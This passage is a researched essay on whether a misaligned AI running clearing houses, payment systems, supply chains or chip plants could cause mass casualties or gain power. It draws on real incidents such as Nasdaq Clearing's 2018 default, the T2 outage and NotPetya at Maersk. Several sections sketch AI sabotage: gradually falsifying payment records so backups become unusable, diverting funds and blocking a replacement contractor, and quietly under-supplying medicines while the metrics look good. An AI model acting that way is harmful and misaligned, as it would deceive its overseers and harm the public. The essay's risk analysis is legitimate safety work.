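A clearing house that ran out of money would pass one member's failure on to all the others. To prevent this, its rules fix in advance whose money it will use, and in what order. Nasdaq Clearing, a Swedish clearing house, had to apply these rules in September 2018, when a Norwegian trader called Einar Aas could not meet a margin call.

Aas had bet that German and Nordic electricity prices would move closer together. On Monday 10 September, the gap between them widened by €5.56, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). The gap had not changed by more than €1.60 in a day since 2011, and the margin model covered changes of up to about €4. Nasdaq Clearing demanded more margin the same day, Aas failed to pay in full, and the firm declared him in default at 8.20 the next morning. It then invited four of its 166 commodities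 members to bid in a closed auction.

The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond Aas's collateral, according to the BIS's *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), an analysis from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. The clearing house covered it in this order:

| Source of money | Amount taken |
|---|---|
| Aas's own collateral and contributions | All of it (the sum is not public) |
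| Nasdaq Clearing's capital for commodities | €7 million, all there was |
| Other members' commodities fund | €107 million out of €166 million |
| A further layer of Nasdaq Clearing's capital, about €19 million | Nothing |
| A general fund covering all its markets | Nothing |
| Extra sums that members had guaranteed | Nothing |

The surviving members had to refill the fund, each paying in about 68 per cent of its earlier contribution. All had done so by the following Monday, and the market stayed open throughout. Nasdaq Clearing put the members' final losses at only 250 to 350 million kronor, roughly €25 million to €35 million.

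The safeguards held, but Aas's losses used up almost two-thirds of the members' fund, even though his portfolio made up less than 5 per cent of the margin pool. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, it had interest-rate contracts with a face value of $9 trillion at a London clearing house. Unwinding them used about a third of Lehman's margin and cost the other members nothing. The BIS attributes the difference mainly to concentration. Lehman's contracts were fairly well balanced and belonged to an even larger market, whereas Aas had one big bet in a small, shrinking one. Nasdaq Clearing had also given him a 50 per cent margin discount on the assumption that German and Nordic prices would keep moving together, and had charged nothing extra for the size of his position.

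An AI that set margins could make the same mistake on a larger scale. If its developers rewarded it for winning business, it might learn that low margins attract traders and rarely lead to losses. Raising margins suddenly is also dangerous, because it forces members to sell assets for cash when prices are already falling. In March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, clearing houses' initial margin requirements rose by about $300 billion.

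People might not notice an error in either direction for some time. Finansinspektionen fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor, partly because it had checked its members' finances only once a year, using their annual reports. Two months after Aas's default, the firm also discovered a configuration error that had made some of its margin calls too small. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not established a causal link between this error and the losses from the default.

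### Two trading programs and a broken storage system

On 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash, a US fund manager set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, the program was set to make up 9 per cent of recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, to about 9 per cent below the previous day's close, and shares in some large companies briefly traded for a penny. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the fall in futures prices, and most share prices had recovered within half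 an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at the most extreme prices.

The failure at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, on 1 August 2012 was simpler and, for the firm, much worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission found that a technician had not copied new software to one of eight servers. On that server, an instruction meant for the new software activated old code that kept sending orders because it no longer registered that earlier ones had gone through. In 45 minutes Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks and lost over $460 million. Knight's staff could have shut the system down at any point, but they didn't know which part was at fault. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old code started running on those too.

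A wrong diagnosis also lengthened the outage of T2 on 27 February 2025. A piece of storage hardware had failed, along with the mechanism that should have taken over from it. Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) reports that technicians first blamed the database. Switching to the backup site would have copied a database error there too, so they held off and searched through transactions for it. They found the real fault in the afternoon, and settlement resumed at six in the evening. T2 had been down for about ten hours, and T2S, the related system for securities, for about eight.

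The outage delayed welfare payments to more than 15,000 people in Greece, as well as many salaries and pensions in Austria. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, noted that it also caused a wave of failed securities trades, some in currencies that T2S doesn't handle. If the outage had continued into the next day, when many public employees and pensioners were due to be paid, it could have affected millions of people.

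T2 had a manual fallback, an emergency channel in which banks submitted each payment by hand. Reuters found that it carried a few dozen payments. On an average day that year, T2 settled more than that about every ten seconds. Ukrainian engineers could restore electricity by driving to substations, but no number of clerks could process T2's payments by hand. In practice, a failed payment system needs another computer system as its fallback, ideally one that doesn't share the fault. PYMNTS's *Europe’s Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* reports that a software update caused two shorter outages on 29 June and 6 July 2026.

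Most failures in finance are much smaller. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) counted 3,383 major incidents at EU financial firms in 2025. Of these, only about 30 affected more than a million transactions, and fewer than 18 per cent affected other financial firms. But these are mostly ordinary breakdowns, in which the system stops and someone notices. A misaligned AI might keep processing wrong decisions for much longer.

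### What AI decides in 2026

Banks already use machine-learning models to judge whether a card payment looks fraudulent, and their computers can refuse it in less than a second without human approval. Customers can usually get a wrong refusal reversed by phoning the bank, but that would be little help if a faulty model refused millions of payments in the same hour.

Older algorithms carry out many trading orders, but firms have been reluctant to let newer kinds of AI make important decisions. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI (complex deep learning, generative AI, and agents that can act by themselves) for core trading and investment, or to decide on loans and insurance. Firms had mostly concluded that the gains weren't worth the risk because such systems were too hard to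 interpret and predict. This commercial judgment could change quickly as the systems improve, as the committee also expected. The committee noted that a firm may profit from an AI agent even if the agent makes markets as a whole more prone to sharp movements.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator, firms said that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned the same year that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading more alike. In 2025 it reported that most authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring firms' use of AI.

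Clearing houses still set margins largely with statistical formulas. Nasdaq Clearing's formula for Aas took a set percentage of the largest price movements over the previous year and added a buffer. EU law requires clearing houses to have significant changes to such models independently validated, which makes it harder to give a new AI this role unnoticed. At Nasdaq Clearing, only a committee of people could decide how to handle a default. In late 2024, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, listed possible uses of AI in clearing houses, including netting members' positions and checking whether members follow the rules.

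Payments may change faster. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive a goal from their user, choose how to reach it, and start transactions and make payments along the way. British rules hold named managers responsible for what a financial firm does. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will keep working, because a manager can't foresee or control everything an agent will do, and the companies that built the agent hold much of the relevant knowledge. They quote a review for the Financial Conduct Authority that also acknowledges a potential gap in responsibility.

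The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI during 2026. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running tests but still judged that firms had not deployed agents in ways that threatened the whole system. In June, the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that autonomous trading agents might amplify volatility if they reacted in unison, and might need new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). By November, the Bank's committee was examining what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

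### How agents can all sell, or all refuse to pay

Suppose bad news lowers share prices by 1 per cent, and AI agents respond by selling enough to lower them by a further $k$ per cent. That fall triggers more sales, which lower prices by another $k^2$ per cent, and so on. If nothing interrupts the process, the total fall in per cent is approximately

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k} \qquad (0 \le k < 1)$$

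With $k = 0.2$ the market falls by 1.25 per cent, and with $k = 0.8$ by 5 per cent. If $k$ reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and prices keep falling until somebody halts trading or decides that shares are a bargain. The value of $k$ depends heavily on how alike the agents are. When they differ, some buy what others sell and $k$ stays low. If most run on the same few models and read the same news, they may all sell together, though none has a wrong goal and each decides sensibly for its owner.

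Some evidence suggests that AI agents would be steadier than people. In 2025, Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, repeated a laboratory experiment on herding with language models in place of professional traders. The models relied more on their own information and followed the crowd less than the traders had. But the experiment gave each participant separate private information. In a real market, agents built on the same model may receive the same information and draw the same conclusion, and so act alike without imitating one another.

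Agents that manage banks' cash could also disrupt payments by delaying them. Banks fund much of what they pay out with money they receive during the day. If a bank's account holds too little, T2 puts the payment in a queue. If every bank's agent learns that it is slightly safer to let others pay first, each will wait for money the others are holding back, and payments will stop even though every bank is solvent and every computer works. Something similar happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when damage to communications in New York kept some banks from paying and others became cautious. The Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion through its emergency window on 12 September, and payments recovered.

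Central banks can do this because they create the money that banks use to settle payments with each other. Exchanges can also halt trading for long periods. The New York Stock Exchange closed for four trading days after the 2001 attacks and for more than four months in 1914. Selling by AI agents could wipe out trillions in paper wealth before anyone halted it, but it would not destroy factories or farms.

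### Could a failure here kill a million people?

A financial collapse can kill by making poor people poorer. The World Bank economists Friedman and Schady estimated that the crisis of 2008 and 2009 led to between 28,000 and 50,000 additional infant deaths in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009. A crisis would have to be about 20 to 35 times as deadly to cause a million such deaths. A worldwide depression lasting years could conceivably do that, but governments would have years to respond.

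A halt in payments could do harm more directly, since shops, fuel suppliers and employers all need to be paid. But people are good at improvising substitutes for money. When a dispute closed Ireland's main banks from May to November 1970, the country kept trading on cheques that nobody could cash, and local publicans often judged whose cheques were good. When Greece shut its banks for three weeks in 2015 and limited withdrawals to €60 a day, cards still worked inside the country, and there was hardship but no famine. During the Iberian blackout of April 2025, generators kept banks' data centres running, but many card terminals stopped working. Most financial firms were operating normally the next day, according to the European Supervisory Authorities.

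Ireland's experience is only partly reassuring. The Irish had plenty of cash, and shopkeepers knew their customers. A supermarket chain today couldn't judge the credit of a million strangers, and its suppliers might be abroad. Banks and the state would have to take over the role that publicans played in Ireland. Alistair Milne, a professor of financial economics, told Reuters that a longer T2 outage would have forced banks to decide whether to credit customers with money that had not arrived. A government could make that decision for them by guaranteeing the payments, and could also ration food and fuel directly.

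No modern economy has lost all its electronic payments for weeks, so any threshold for catastrophe is a guess. A stoppage of a day or two would mostly cause delays and some panic. After a week or two, businesses that buy on short credit would start to run out of stock. To kill more than a million people, a stoppage would probably have to last at least a month or two across several large countries and include cards and cash machines, and governments would also have to fail to organise credit or rationing. To cause such a stoppage, an AI running one payment system would also have to disable retail payments and keep engineers from starting a replacement.

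Corrupted records could cause a longer stoppage than broken equipment because, as the technicians' mistaken theory about T2 illustrates, a backup that copies every change also copies every false one. If an AI scrambled the accounts in a single day, staff could go back to the previous night's copy and rebuild the day's payments from the messages that banks had sent. That would take days or weeks of miserable work. To make the records unrecoverable, the AI would have to falsify them gradually for months, until the clean copies were too old to use. It would also have to falsify the matching records at thousands of banks, which check their balances against the central bank's every day. Control of a single function would not give it nearly that much access.

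The same checks limit how much power an AI could gain from running payments. Diverting one part in 100,000 of T2's daily value would bring it about €19 million a day, enough to buy a lot of computing power or hire a lot of people. But for almost every euro that passes through T2, some bank is expecting the money and would complain within hours if it didn't arrive. The AI could also delay payments to a company hired to replace it, using the power to exclude that Farrell and Newman attribute to states. But the central bank could then tell the company's bank to credit the money anyway, and a court could void any transfer the AI had made. To prevent that, the AI would need some power over the officials and judges, which control of the payment system does not provide.

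## Moving food, fuel and medicine

Getting a carton of yogurt to a shop takes a series of decisions. The retailer forecasts demand and orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a dairy. If the dairy can't make enough, the wholesaler decides which shops go short. Planners choose a lorry and a route, and warehouse staff pick and load the goods in a workable order. Imports also pass through a port, where somebody decides where each ship docks, which containers come off first and which lorry collects them. Fuel and medicine require much the same decisions, though a lot of fuel travels by pipeline and the law restricts who may handle medicines.

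Software has made many of these decisions for decades. Under one common rule, each product has a target stock level, and every day the software orders enough to bring the stock on hand and on order back up to it. An employee can check the order with a calculator. An AI agent can also change the order after reading a storm warning or a supplier's email, which is useful but much harder to check.

### What agents decide in 2026

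The US retailer Walmart already lets software move some stock without waiting for a person. Walmart (2025) describes a system in Mexico that detects when a shop has too much of a product and automatically redirects supplies to other shops, and puts the savings at more than $55 million. At a fresh-food warehouse in Costa Rica, software plans delivery routes and matches orders to expected demand before the first employee arrives. Walmart said more recently that AI agents also help decide where to keep stock and coordinate deliveries.

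Indira Uppuluri, who heads Walmart's supply chain technology, told Supply Chain Dive that its systems can correct stock problems "without requiring constant manual intervention". But in an interview with CIO Dive, also carried by CFO Dive (2026), she said that in response to a sudden fire, the systems would propose actions and employees would carry them out. Walmart therefore seems to leave routine corrections to software and keep people involved in emergencies.

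Other companies are moving the same way. *Retailers bet on AI for supply chain, 'smart' shopping* (Gross, 2026) reports that retailers planned to speed up their use of AI in the second half of 2026. *Multi-agent AI systems are taking over supply chain execution* (Daws, 2026) describes a shift from forecasting dashboards to agents that act on the forecasts. Blue Yonder, which sells supply chain software to many large retailers, is replacing its dashboards with agents that people supervise (Wilson, *Supply chain agents replace apps as Blue Yonder rethinks work*, 2026). All of these companies have something to sell, and "supervised" could mean checking every order, skimming a weekly summary, or anything in between.

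### Agents that order too much

Researchers often test ordering decisions with the beer game, a training exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and deliveries take weeks. Players tend to forget goods they have ordered but not yet received, so they order again, and a small rise in customer demand becomes a large swing in orders at the factory. Economists call this the bullwhip effect.

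Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced the players with language models. In the best setup, which included shared data and limits on orders, the agents' costs were up to 80 per cent lower than student teams' costs. But the same model could place quite different orders when it faced identical demand a second time, and these differences grew further up the supply chain, towards the factory. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) also found a bullwhip effect among AI agents, though the swings were much smaller and steadier than those people produce. Agents may well do this job better than people on most days, which gives companies a good reason to hand it over.

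AI agents can also manage a supply chain badly without anyone noticing. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), another simulated supply chain, the variance of the AI retailers' orders was 7 to 25 times the variance of customers' demand, compared with 6 to 7 times for a standard ordering rule. One typical retailer's successive orders were 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0 and 24 units. Yet the agents met at least 94 per cent of customers' demand in every game, so a manager who checked only whether goods were in stock would have seen little wrong.

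Warnings of a shortage seem to make AI agents' ordering worse. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, told agents that a storm had a 50 per cent chance of closing a port. The closure would hold up four units a day for three days, so a sensible importer would order about $0.5 \times 3 \times 4 = 6$ extra units. The AI-run chains ordered up to about four times as much extra stock as a chain that followed this rule, and most of them stocked up even at firms that the port did not supply directly. On average the warning raised costs for all four models, though the rise was statistically significant for only two, while the best conventional rule saved money with the same warning.

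In medicine, the harm would include shortages as well as cost. Joo and colleagues cite a simulation of a drug supply in which early alerts led AI buyers to more than double their stockpiling while the total supply hardly changed. Hospitals that stockpile in those conditions leave less for others. People hoard too, but agents built on the same model might all start at once, just as they might all sell at once in a financial market.

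### Maersk, June 2017

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya, which had spread through tax software widely used in Ukraine, disabled the computers of Maersk, a Danish company that handled an estimated 15 to 20 per cent of the world's container shipping. A Dutch broadcaster quoted by Fortune (2017) reported that the malware struck 17 of Maersk's container terminals. *Cyberattack blocks Maersk terminals, new orders* (2017) counts 76 terminals in the company's network.

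The ships sailed normally, but staff at the affected terminals could not look up who owned a container or where it was going. Maersk's chief executive told investors that these terminals moved no cargo for up to two days. Some took longer to recover. Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reports that the largest cargo terminal in the Port of Los Angeles stayed shut until 1 July, and The Maritime Executive's *APM-Run Terminal May Have Had Cyber Loopholes* (2017) reports that two terminals in Rotterdam closed for a week. DutchNews.nl's *Smart port in Rotterdam confounded by cyber attack* (2017) differs slightly, reporting that the older Rotterdam terminal partly reopened after three days. Its cranes worked independently of the computer system, so staff could move containers by hand. The newer, fully automated terminal stood idle.

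Elsewhere employees organised the work with WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said afterwards that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, work he would have expected to take six months. iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection* quotes him as saying that staff meanwhile handled 80 per cent of the normal volume manually, and puts the cost at $250 million to $300 million. The 80 per cent is a company-wide average that includes terminals the malware never reached, so the worst-hit terminals must have handled much less.

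Luck also helped Maersk recover. Andy Greenberg later reported in *Wired* that the servers holding the map of the company's network had copied one another's data, and that the malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected before the attack.

### UNFI, June 2025

United Natural Foods (UNFI) is a US grocery wholesaler that supplies more than 30,000 shops and other locations from 52 warehouses, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025). It noticed intruders in its network on 5 June 2025 and shut the whole network down the next day. Ordering, picking and shipping stopped. Food Trade News' *Cyberattack Hit Could Cost As Much As $425 Million At UNFI* (2025) lists more than 500 Whole Foods shops among those affected, along with many independent grocers.

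During the cyberattack on UNFI, a grocery distributor, managers couldn't phone warehouse staff to tell them to stay at home. A forklift driver told Bloomberg, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2025), that some drivers came back two days later to prepare shipments with pen and paper. A group of co-operative grocers asked UNFI to send its top-selling products first. By the Monday, a Whole Foods in Manhattan had run out of ice cream, white bread and yogurt. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Whole Foods' working to restock shelves as distributor faces cyberattack* mentions a New York chain that contacted other suppliers and a bakery that had no ingredients left for its cakes. The attack affected medicines too. Legal Insurrection, a political blog and not a strong source, reports that only about half of the affected pharmacies in Minnesota kept operating.

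Online ordering returned on 16 June, and UNFI described its capacity as broadly back to normal by 26 June, although several grocers said that full service took until July. UNFI's *United Natural Foods, Inc. Provides Business Update* estimates the lost sales at $350 million to $400 million. The company's annual sales are about $31.7 billion, or $87 million a day, so it lost the equivalent of four to five normal days. If all of the loss fell in the 20 days between the shutdown and 26 June, the company still made almost 80 per cent of its normal sales over that period. The ordering system was working again for ten of those days, so the first week must have been far worse than that average.

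### How long the shelves last

Suppose shops hold $S$ days' worth of stock. Deliveries fall to a fraction $c$ of normal, and customers buy a fraction $d$ of what they usually buy. The shelves are then empty after

$$T = \frac{S}{d - c} \text{ days} \qquad (d > c)$$

With six days of stock and normal buying, the shelves would be empty after $6/0.4 = 15$ days if manual working kept supply at 60 per cent of capacity, and after $6/0.8 = 7.5$ days if it kept supply at 20 per cent.

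| What customers buy | Deliveries at 60% of normal | Deliveries at 20% of normal |
|---|---|---|
| 150% of normal (panic buying) | 6.7 days | 4.6 days |
| 100% | 15 days | 7.5 days |
| 80% (mild rationing) | 30 days | 10 days |
| 60% (strict rationing) | Never | 15 days |

Maersk took ten days to rebuild its systems. If a repair took that long, shops receiving 60 per cent of their normal deliveries would not run out of stock unless people panicked. At 20 per cent, they would run out before the repair was finished unless goods were rationed.

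Substitution raises $c$. If other suppliers can provide another 10 per cent of normal deliveries, stocks that would have lasted 15 days last 20, but those that would have lasted 7.5 days last only 8.6. Outside help and rationing both help much more where manual working is already going fairly well, so a company that lets its manual skills decline also gets less out of every other emergency measure.

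Panic buying is the most likely of these complications. In May 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut its pipeline for about five days because of a ransomware attack. The pipeline carried about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Thousands of filling stations ran dry, many of them because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

Shops with empty shelves can still sell whatever arrives each day. The United States has roughly 3,800 kilocalories of food available per person per day, including what people throw away. If deliveries fell to 60 per cent of normal, about 2,300 would remain, which is enough if people share it reasonably evenly. At 20 per cent, only 760 would remain, and a population living on that for a couple of months would start to die in large numbers. But a country that could move only a fifth of its normal freight would presumably move staple foods before less urgent goods,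 so it could still deliver much more than a fifth of its food. For a sudden stoppage to kill a million people, deliveries would have to stay very low for many weeks across a large country, and the government would have to fail to put food and medicine first. People who depend on insulin would be in danger much sooner.

### Whether anyone could hold it

The main reason to doubt that logistics is a chokepoint is that thousands of firms run it. In Rotterdam, Maersk's terminals accounted for about a third of the port's turnover, and its two large competitors kept working. UNFI's customers could look for other wholesalers. Even an AI that ran all of Maersk or all of UNFI could not starve a city. Lorry drivers and shopkeepers can also arrange deliveries between themselves without a computer, but banks' customers could not make T2's payments that way.

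Competitors can help only as far as their spare capacity allows, though. Joo and colleagues examined ship arrivals at 136 ports around the time of 240 tropical storms. When ports recovered at least half of the traffic lost in a disruption, the backlog typically took four times as long to clear as the disruption had lasted. On that basis, a three-day closure causes 12 further days of delay. Ports and warehouses with so little spare capacity can't easily take on the business of a large competitor that has stopped operating.

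Shared software is a more serious weakness because it can stop competing firms on the same day. In November 2024 ransomware hit Blue Yonder. ASIS International's *Starbucks, Grocers Revert to Manual Processes After Ransomware Attack* reports that the attack disrupted staff scheduling at about 11,000 Starbucks shops in North America and the warehouse systems for fresh food at two competing British supermarket chains, Morrisons and Sainsbury's. Customers who switched from Morrisons to Sainsbury's would have met the same problem. Less than two years later, Blue Yonder was moving its customers from dashboards to AI agents. If those agents shared a flaw, such as the tendency to over-order after a warning, it could affect many retailers at once, and none of them could detect it by comparing its own orders with a competitor's. Walmart has a similar problem within one company because it uses the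 same technology from Chile to South Africa.

People are also becoming less able to improvise. In Rotterdam, the terminal with old-fashioned cranes reopened first. Some of UNFI's warehouses pick dry groceries entirely by machine, and people may struggle to work in them with pen and paper. Snabe warned in 2018 that once documents and ships were fully digital, companies could no longer overcome an attack with "human resilience". He was talking about hackers, but the effect would be the same if a misaligned AI stopped the cranes.

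Even so, an AI would find it very hard to keep control of logistics if people wanted it back. A government can requisition lorries, fuel and warehouses, and soldiers can load the lorries. Delivery would be rough and wasteful for a while, but it doesn't need to be efficient to keep people alive. This would change if driverless lorries and automated warehouses replaced most of the workers, and the machines obeyed only the AI.

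### Shortages that nobody records

A sudden stop in deliveries would be noticed, but an AI could also send goods to the wrong places for years while every delivery arrived on time. Suppose a pharmacy needs 100 packs of an epilepsy drug a month, and an AI trained to cut waste sends it 95 per cent of what it sold the month before. The pharmacy sells all 95 packs, so the next month it receives about 90, and after a year it receives $100 \times 0.95^{12} \approx 54$ packs. The company's figures would look excellent throughout, with no waste and forecasts that matched sales, because sales records don't include patients who couldn't get the drug.

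The pharmacist would notice within a month or two and complain. But if the complaint went to another AI agent, or to a manager who trusted the figures, the problem might go uncorrected for a long time. Counting prescriptions that pharmacies could not fill, or comparing deliveries with the number of patients in each area, would reveal the error much sooner than any check on the AI's forecasts.

Misallocation has killed on a much larger scale than this. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, happened when the food supply was only about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years. Wartime inflation had pushed the price of rice beyond what rural labourers could pay. Other scholars think the harvest was much worse than Sen's figures suggest, but few deny that the distribution of food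 made the famine deadlier.

An AI that sent grain wherever it fetched the highest price could cause a similar famine in a poor country even if deliveries never stopped, but only if the government let the famine continue for months, as Bengal's did. Starvation on that scale can't be hidden from the people living through it, and officials who wanted to stop it could buy grain and hand it out without taking control of the AI. A shortage of an epilepsy drug would be much easier to overlook, but it would kill far fewer people.

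## Making advanced chips

Chipmaking matters here because AI runs on advanced chips and needs new ones, both to keep running and to expand. People currently run the plants that make them. If AI took over this work, a misaligned AI might no longer have any practical reason to keep people alive and cooperative. A halt in chip production would not cause immediate deaths, because hospitals, power stations and phones would keep working with the chips they already have.

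### From design to finished chip

Designing an advanced chip usually takes one to three years. Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and software converts the code into billions of transistors, finds a place for each and connects them. Other programs check that the circuit matches the code, that signals arrive on time, and that a plant can print the layout. The company orders masks, the plates that carry the chip's patterns, only after these checks.

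A chip plant, or fab, makes chips on a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon. ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* describes the process. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine projects a mask's pattern onto the resist. Etching removes the film that the resist no longer covers, and a beam of ions changes how well parts of the silicon conduct. The plant repeats this cycle dozens of times to build the chip up in layers. Testers then probe every chip on the wafer and send the working ones for packaging, which joins AI chips to stacks of fast memory.

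The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, estimated in 2021 that an advanced wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in the plant, and that packaging and final tests add about six more weeks. Very few companies can do some of this work.

| Part of the chain | Companies at the leading edge |
|---|---|
| Design software | Mainly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens |
| Lithography machines for the finest patterns | ASML alone |
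| Making the wafers | TSMC for most of them, also Samsung and Intel |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |

If ASML, a Dutch company, stopped work, the machines already in use would keep printing chips until they needed its parts or engineers. A stoppage at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, would cut off supplies much sooner. TSMC had 72.5 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), while Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC had 5.4 per cent (蘇, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, 2026). Samsung's contract business would have to grow about twelvefold to replace TSMC's.

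These shares depend on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, expects TSMC to have only 44 per cent of a broader market that includes companies making chips for themselves. But both figures combine older and newer kinds of chip, and TSMC's position is stronger in the newer ones. A 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy BCG estimated that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the most advanced capacity at the time. Competitors have the technology but lack the capacity to take over TSMC's orders. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation on the market before TSMC.

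TSMC has little slack of its own. Zeng describes its plants for the previous, 3-nanometre generation as fully booked, with a target of 165,000 wafers a month. A plant that is busy for a fraction $u$ of the time can catch up only in the remaining $1-u$, so after a stoppage of $D$ days it needs

$$\frac{u}{1-u}\,D \text{ days}$$

to clear the backlog. At 95 per cent use, one lost day takes 19 days to make up.

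### What software and AI decide in 2026

Software has run much of the daily work in fabs for decades. Overhead vehicles carry wafers between machines, scheduling programs choose which batch goes next, and control programs adjust a machine's settings based on measurements of the wafers it has just processed. At Samsung, people still maintain the equipment, supply parts and look after the buildings, according to the Korean reporter 이 (2026), in *[단독] 삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다*. Samsung has set up a team to give that work to robots and plans to choose partners by the end of 2026, evaluate the technology in 2027 and bring robots into its plants from 2028.

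Wang (2026), in *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance*, expects preventive maintenance to come first. Preparations are at an early stage. *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance* (Chen, 2026) reports that the three memory makers are working on a common standard for charging mobile robots. Samsung still aims to have unmanned fabs by 2030, according to *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026). That seems optimistic, because the first of these robots arrive only two years before then.

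Saleem presents the plan as Samsung's response to a costly dispute over bonuses. If that is right, Samsung wants to remove the workers' power to stop the plant. People would need the same power if the plant's AI turned out to be misaligned.

Most of the figures for newer AI in fabs come from companies with an interest in them. Intel spent eight months using AI agents, coordinated through a platform called Seeq, to look after critical equipment. According to *인텔 팹에 들어간 '에이전틱 AI'…이상 감지 30% 단축·750만 달러 절감* (이, 2026), the agents found anomalies 30 per cent faster and saved about $7.5 million a year in a single case. One successful case is weak evidence of the average result. Nvidia announced in 2024 that TSMC was putting its software for calculating mask patterns into production, and claimed that 350 of its systems could replace 40,000 conventional ones. This would be a large gain in speed, but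 the software does a calculation that engineers have already specified.

The boldest claims concern design. In June 2026 Cadence announced a "fully autonomous virtual engineer" for chip design, built with Nvidia's AI models (Evertiq, *Cadence unveils fully autonomous virtual engineer for chip design*, 2026). Synopsys followed in September with seven specialised agents, due for general release by the end of the year (Downing, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*, 2026). *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026), a survey of these products, reports that the companies mean different things by "autonomous" and that older, conventional programs still check the circuits that all their agents propose. As long as people control those programs, the agents can't approve their own designs.

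Independent tests can produce weaker results than developers report. In 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that a learning system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. Two years later, researchers at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older techniques usually did better. Google objected that the San Diego team had skipped an important stage of training. Most of the evidence for the 2026 agents' abilities still comes from their developers' announcements.

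### What control of the plants would bring

Suppose an AI made the final decisions in TSMC's plants, including whose orders to start and when. If its training had rewarded it for revenue, it might keep delaying small customers' orders to fill large customers' orders first. The small customers' products would become scarce, as cars did in the chip shortage of 2021. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the shortage cut carmakers' output by 7.7 million vehicles that year and their sales by $210 billion. That was more than any single hurricane has cost, but the shortage was far from a mass-casualty catastrophe.

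A shortage lasting years would be more dangerous, because ventilators, water pumps and the grid's relays all need spare parts. But most of these use older kinds of chip, which many plants can make. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC earned 79 per cent of its wafer revenue from 7-nanometre and newer generations in the third quarter of 2026. Governments would also have months or years to decide who got the remaining chips.

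People could stop such an AI by cutting the plant's power, but doing so could ruin many wafers and disrupt production for weeks. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, Samsung had to shut its plant in Austin. The company lost about 71,000 wafers, and the plant took roughly six weeks to return to normal, although the power cut lasted only days. Building a replacement takes far longer. TSMC announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024.

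It would be harder for the AI to take the chips for itself. Customers know how many wafers they have ordered, and a finished wafer is useless without packaging, memory, a data centre and electricity. The AI could more easily deny chips to others, including anyone trying to build a rival system, but its victims would still have the chips they had already bought.

### How fast existing chips would wear out

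A long halt in production would affect AI more than almost anyone else. Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model provides a starting point. In 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, Meta counted 148 GPU faults and 72 faults in the GPUs' memory. The market research firm TrendForce relayed an estimate that this comes to about 9 per cent a year. If every fault permanently destroyed a GPU, the yearly failure rate $\lambda$ and the half-life would be

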